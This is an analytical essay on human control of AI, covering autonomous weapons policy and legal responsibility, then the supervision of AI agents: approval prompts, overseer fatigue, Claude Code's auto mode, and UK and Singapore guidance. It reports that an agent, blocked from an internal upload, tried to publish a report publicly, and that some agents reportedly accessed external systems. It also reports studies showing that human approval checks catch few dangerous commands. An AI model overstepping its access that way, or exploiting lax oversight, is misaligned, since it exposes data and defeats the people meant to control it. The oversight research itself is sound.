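On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appeared to be public by early December. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify whether that action must come before or after an attack.

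The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems on which American forces depend. An army has good reason not to rely on a weapon that its supplier can switch off, but the policy also removes the developer as a possible check. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic earlier in the year, after the AI company refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

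A Senate committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific in its draft defence bill, approved on 10 June. The bill would require weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The records might help the officer with the list most, since investigators could compare the information the software had with what the screen showed. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate's text was uncertain to pass Congress.

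The military is also reorganising around these weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September order to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

### What a commander is responsible for

Even if whoever launches a weapon is responsible for what it does, a court still has to establish what the commander could foresee and what counted as the attack. Many people think the launcher's responsibility means the existing law of war already solves the problem. According to Prompt Media, the UN's position is that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

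Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider first:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians are nearby;
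- whether it can comply with the law of war in that place;
- whether the mission needs closer human supervision;
- whether staff could switch it off immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software;
- how well its operators are trained.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it. A commander who honestly misjudges the weapon may be careless, but war crimes usually require intention or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict. The commander's state may still be liable.

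What a commander knew about an attack depends partly on how much counts as a single attack. Under Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify its targets, and must not launch it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, but doesn't specify how much a single attack can include.

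Suppose a commander sends autonomous drones to patrol a district for a week. They strike 100 times, and each strike has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian by mistake. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander knew of only a small risk in each and never considered any particular target. If the whole patrol counts as one attack, the commander could expect about five mistaken strikes, with only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of none.

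Treating the patrol as one attack therefore makes it easier to show that the commander knew civilians would die. But it also lets the commander weigh the week's total military advantage against the total harm to civilians, so a valuable strike on Monday could help justify a pointless one on Friday. Protocol I limits this by prohibiting bombardment that treats clearly separate targets in a town as a single target. The United States and Israel aren't parties to it, although they accept some of its rules as customary law.

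Scholars disagree about whether a commander's decision in advance can provide enough human control. Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that anyone who uses them elsewhere is clearly culpable. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance, but they don't think current procedures are good enough. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes that commanders set directives before deployment.

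The disagreement shrinks as the weapon's task becomes more limited in time and area. A commander who launches a weapon that can operate for only ten minutes over one hillside has nearly made the decision Asaro wants a human to make, but one who sends it on a week-long patrol over a district has not.

### Whether approval is worth the delay

The best argument for requiring a person to approve each attack is that people can notice things the designers never anticipated, such as a soldier trying to surrender in an unusual way. A person can also refuse an unlawful order, and an investigator can ask someone who obeyed one to explain why. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could lead to indiscriminate attacks and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

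The best argument against requiring human approval is that waiting for it can kill the people a weapon is supposed to protect. The crew of a ship under attack from dozens of missiles can't approve every interception in time. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argues in *War on the Rocks* that autonomy is necessary because the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Approval also takes staff. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, and that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. It is inconsistent about how autonomous drones have become, reporting both that nobody has fielded one that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

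The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence, which the American directive already treats separately, but weak for an officer approving a list of names. The people on the list may not be attacking anyone at that moment, and the officer has 20 seconds only because the commander wants to get through the names quickly. Critics are right to call such approval a mere signature, but the army could give the officer more time instead of removing the officer.

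Jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator, is harder to deal with. One compromise is to let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, but not choose another. The operator still chooses the target, but cannot call off the attack if a civilian arrives after the link fails.

### What states have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of them. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In September 2026, its expert group agreed on possible elements of a future agreement but did not settle whether it would be binding.

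At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, governments gave experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

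The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The agreement would probably not cover an officer working from a list of targets that a system helped to identify, because Prompt Media distinguishes such systems from weapons that attack without human intervention.

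Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Supporters could then agree on stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join, just as the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement. The word "involved" could also cover an officer who spends only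 20 seconds reviewing each name on a target list.

The nuclear commitment is narrower and easier to keep because it concerns one decision that a few people make, but it has a similar gap. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so a president could make the final decision to launch at targets that software had chosen.

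## Supervising AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with limited human input, and may take hundreds of actions to finish a single job. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) gives the definition the ICO adopted in October, under which an agent has tools, memory and some autonomy in using them, and may pursue "intermediate, self-defined objectives" on the way to its goal. Nobody asks for those intermediate steps individually, so a rule that requires a human in the loop has to specify which steps need one.

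### What approval costs and what it misses

Suppose the bank gives an agent a backlog of 30 loan applications. The agent takes ten steps on each one, or 300 in total. For each application, it uses eight steps to read documents, look up records or do calculations, one to email the applicant about missing papers, and one to issue the decision.

An employee could approve every step, only the emails and decisions, or only the decisions at the end. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of the time this takes. People without a software background took 142 seconds to approve or deny 18 everyday actions by a simulated assistant one at a time, or about 8 seconds per action. A proper check at the bank would probably take at least a minute.

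| The employee approves | Approvals | Time at 8 seconds each | Time at one minute each | What the employee doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 300 | 40 minutes | 5 hours | How the steps fit together |
| Each email and decision | 60 | 8 minutes | 1 hour | The 240 steps behind them, such as a misread payslip |
| The 30 decisions, at the end | 30 | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | The same 240 steps, and 30 emails that have already gone out |

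At 20 minutes per application, staff would need ten hours to process the backlog by hand. Carefully approving every step would therefore use up half the time that the agent saves. Reviewers might still miss mistakes, because looking up an address and sending a letter both seem harmless, even if the address belongs to another customer.

Approving only some steps takes less work than approving every one, but somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are risky. A step that nobody thought of as risky goes ahead without approval.

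### How people respond to approval prompts

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent activity on Anthropic's developer platform in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code and can ask permission before it acts.

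Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and people may also reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

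Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company's research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers rejected only six commands that the checker allowed.

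Suppose one step in 300 is dangerous and each approval takes 8 seconds. At the testers' catch rate, people would spend about five hours approving or rejecting steps for each dangerous command they stopped. That might be worthwhile if the command would have deleted a customer database. But if people reviewed every step with the checker already running, they would spend about 117 hours for each additional dangerous command they caught.

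These figures come from a company that benefits if people let its agents run longer. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database was at stake. The published results don't show how often the checker blocked safe commands in the experiment. Anthropic reports that serious unintended harm was more than twice as common in manually approved sessions as in auto mode sessions (6.3 against 2.4 per cent), but it counted only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and users chose the mode themselves.

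Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, which moves users from a human-in-the-loop role to a human-on-the-loop role.

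Other research suggests that some of them are paying less attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figures may be worse. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

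Many prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt wasn't informative enough. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script without showing what the script does, so an employee who approves it has agreed to something they haven't seen.

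One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan tested this by asking one group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, while another group approved every action individually. The simulated assistant attempted 11 actions that its task required and 7 that went beyond it. People who set rules blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 per cent for people who approved each action.

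The rules did little because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since few people mind an assistant phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but they also approved most requests to read private messages. The people with rules felt as much in control as the other groups did, so an overseer's confidence is a poor measure of oversight.

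Limiting what an agent can access may work better than asking people to approve more of its actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. This helps with writing code, which can stay in the sandbox until somebody checks it, but less with the bank's emails, which have to be sent outside it.

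### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers can't test everything that an agent might do, and people can't find every error by reading its final output, so somebody has to follow its work as it happens.
2. This takes sustained attention, an up-to-date picture of the task and skill in the underlying work.
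3. Extended use of AI systems erodes all of these.
4. Human oversight therefore gets worse as people rely on agents more, unless developers and deployers actively support the overseer.

One of the two claims in the third step is that people tire during a session. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 to 5 per cent, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

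The other claim is that people lose their skills over months or years. Bainbridge argued this about older kinds of automation, and it is plausible for agents, but the evidence there is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own experience and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI isn't the same as checking an agent's work. Someone who reviews code all day might lose the ability to write it and still become better at spotting certain faults. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for a year, plant errors in the agents' work at intervals, and compare the reviewers with colleagues who do the work by hand.

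Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations over accurate ones. They don't measure this effect.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is convincing for anyone who approves actions as they happen, but less so for someone who reviews finished work, which is closer to evaluating a search result.

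Tiredness alone would justify most of Mitchell and colleagues' practical proposals, even if the claim about long-term skills is wrong. Besides planting known errors and having overseers record their own view first, they suggest that developers group related actions so people can judge them together. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

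### When an agent's actions bind the person who uses it

The bank's agent might email an applicant an offer of £50,000 when the bank's limit is £20,000. In contract law, it usually doesn't help the bank that no one reviewed the offer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Its drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but the wording also covers agents that use language models.

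The UN's trade law body, UNCITRAL, addressed unexpected actions in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An applicant who asked for £15,000 and was offered £5 million should realise that something has gone wrong, but one who asked for £50,000 and got it would have no reason to suspect anything.

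Courts have had to decide whose knowledge matters when software makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program, which always responded to the same inputs in the same way. This test is hard to apply to an agent that works out its own steps. A court might look instead at what the person who instructed the agent knew, or at what the bank later learned and failed to act on.

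Agency law, which covers people who act for others, offers an analogy. An employer is bound by what its agent does with permission, and also by what the agent does without it if the employer's own conduct made the agent appear to have permission. If the bank lets software send offers in its name, applicants can reasonably assume the offers are genuine. A human agent who goes beyond their authority may have to compensate the person they misled, but software can't, so the bank is the obvious party to sue, as Air Canada was over its chatbot.

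Terms of service mainly govern the relationship between the developer and the user. They may make the user responsible for everything the agent does, although consumer law can invalidate unfair terms. They don't bind an applicant who never agreed to them.

An instruction given in advance can therefore bind the bank to a contract. It usually doesn't count as human involvement in each later decision under data protection law, because the ICO's draft criteria require a person to review each decision before it takes effect. A simple fixed rule, such as refusing anyone under 18, may be an exception. But if the bank tells the agent to refuse people who seem unlikely to repay, the agent evaluates each applicant, and the manager who wrote the instruction has never considered any of them.

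### What the British regulator expects

On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had accessed external systems during testing and deployment.

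Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out the ICO's current expectations, which go beyond human approval. Organisations should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and match the safeguards to the risk. The ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach, along with limits on the data and tools an agent can use. It suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner and give it a defined purpose and permissions. Deployers should also be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

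Organisations have to look at the whole workflow when they assess automated decisions. Suppose an agent reads 200 job applications, researches the candidates and sends a recruiter the best ten. The recruiter interviews all ten and chooses one. That is a real decision about ten people, but no human has considered the other 190. According to the ICO, human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful human involvement.

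According to the ICO, neither the provider's terms nor the user's instruction gives a lawful basis for everything an agent later does with personal data. The ICO also says that whoever sets the permissions and access controls may be legally responsible for how the agent uses people's data, although some developers say they are responsible only for the initial development, maintenance and security of their systems.

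These expectations are in some tension with the evidence on prompts. The ICO accepts that extra notifications and approval steps may add "friction" but thinks they may be necessary to keep people informed. If the bank sends its employee a notification for every record the agent opens, the employee will probably stop reading them. It would be better to keep a full log for investigators and interrupt the employee only when a decision is needed.

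Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, deals with this problem more directly. It also recommends that organisations limit agents' access and tools and require a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. But because of automation bias, it advises them to keep testing whether the human approvals still work. The framework is voluntary and covers harms of all kinds, whereas the ICO can fine organisations, but only for breaches of the laws it enforces. According to Malcolm, the ICO also co-sponsored a resolution on agents that the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide group of data protection authorities, adopted in November.

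### Control over each action and control over the system

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and using AI for good.

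A demand that humans "always" keep control is compatible with auto mode, which came into wide use in the same months, if control means deciding whether and how a system runs. The bank can decide which applications the agent handles, what it can access, how much it can spend and when to switch it off, without approving any of the 300 steps. Burnham's first guardrail describes this kind of control, since people can step in only if a system is already running.

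Control over the system isn't enough for actions that nobody can undo. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it hadn't, a manager could have stopped the agent but not made the report secret again. A sensible rule would require approval for a short list of irreversible actions, or ban them outright, and rely on limits and monitoring for other actions.

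Control over individual actions isn't enough either. An employee who approves each email may not know that the bank has started a hundred more agents, or that a new version of the model has changed how the agents treat self-employed people. Somebody has to be able to see such changes and stop all the agents at once.

Burnham was mostly concerned with AI systems that help build more capable ones. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. The AI Security Institute told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If so, being able to switch systems off may not be enough, because people also need to recognise when to do it. President Trump has dismissed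 the need for international guardrails, so a binding agreement that includes the United States looks unlikely for now.

### Who should carry the duty

The argument for placing the duty on the organisation is that it makes most of the choices that determine whether oversight works. The bank decides how many agents each employee supervises, which actions need approval and whether employees get breaks. It can also pay for logs and automated checks. An employee who has clicked through 200 prompts can do little about these conditions, and a rule that blames the employee for missing a problem in the next prompt gives the bank no reason to change them.

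A duty on the organisation could also be easier to test. If a bank plants one wrong action a day for each of its ten overseers, it will have about 200 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. Each individual would have only 20 results, and a margin of about 22 points is too wide to judge them by. The tests therefore suit a duty on the bank much better than a disciplinary process against employees. This would also ease Mitchell and colleagues' worry that monitoring overseers, as they propose, is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to rate staff.

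The argument against this duty is that an organisation can satisfy it on paper by writing a policy and naming an owner for each agent, then carry on as before. The named owner may become another moral crumple zone if they can't limit the agent's permissions or shut it down. Employees may take less care if they know that only the bank will answer for mistakes. The bank also can't foresee everything, such as an employee switching off a safeguard to finish early.

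These objections support keeping some individual responsibility, but not making it the main safeguard. The bank could be liable to the applicant for what its agents do, while employees would answer to the bank for things they can control, such as ignoring a clear warning or disabling a check.

Cost is a more serious problem. A large bank can afford to rotate staff and plant errors to test them, but a plumber who uses an agent to send invoices is both the organisation and the overseer, and someone who uses an agent at home has no employer. For these people, the developer is in the best position to take on much of the duty, because it chooses the default settings that most users never change.
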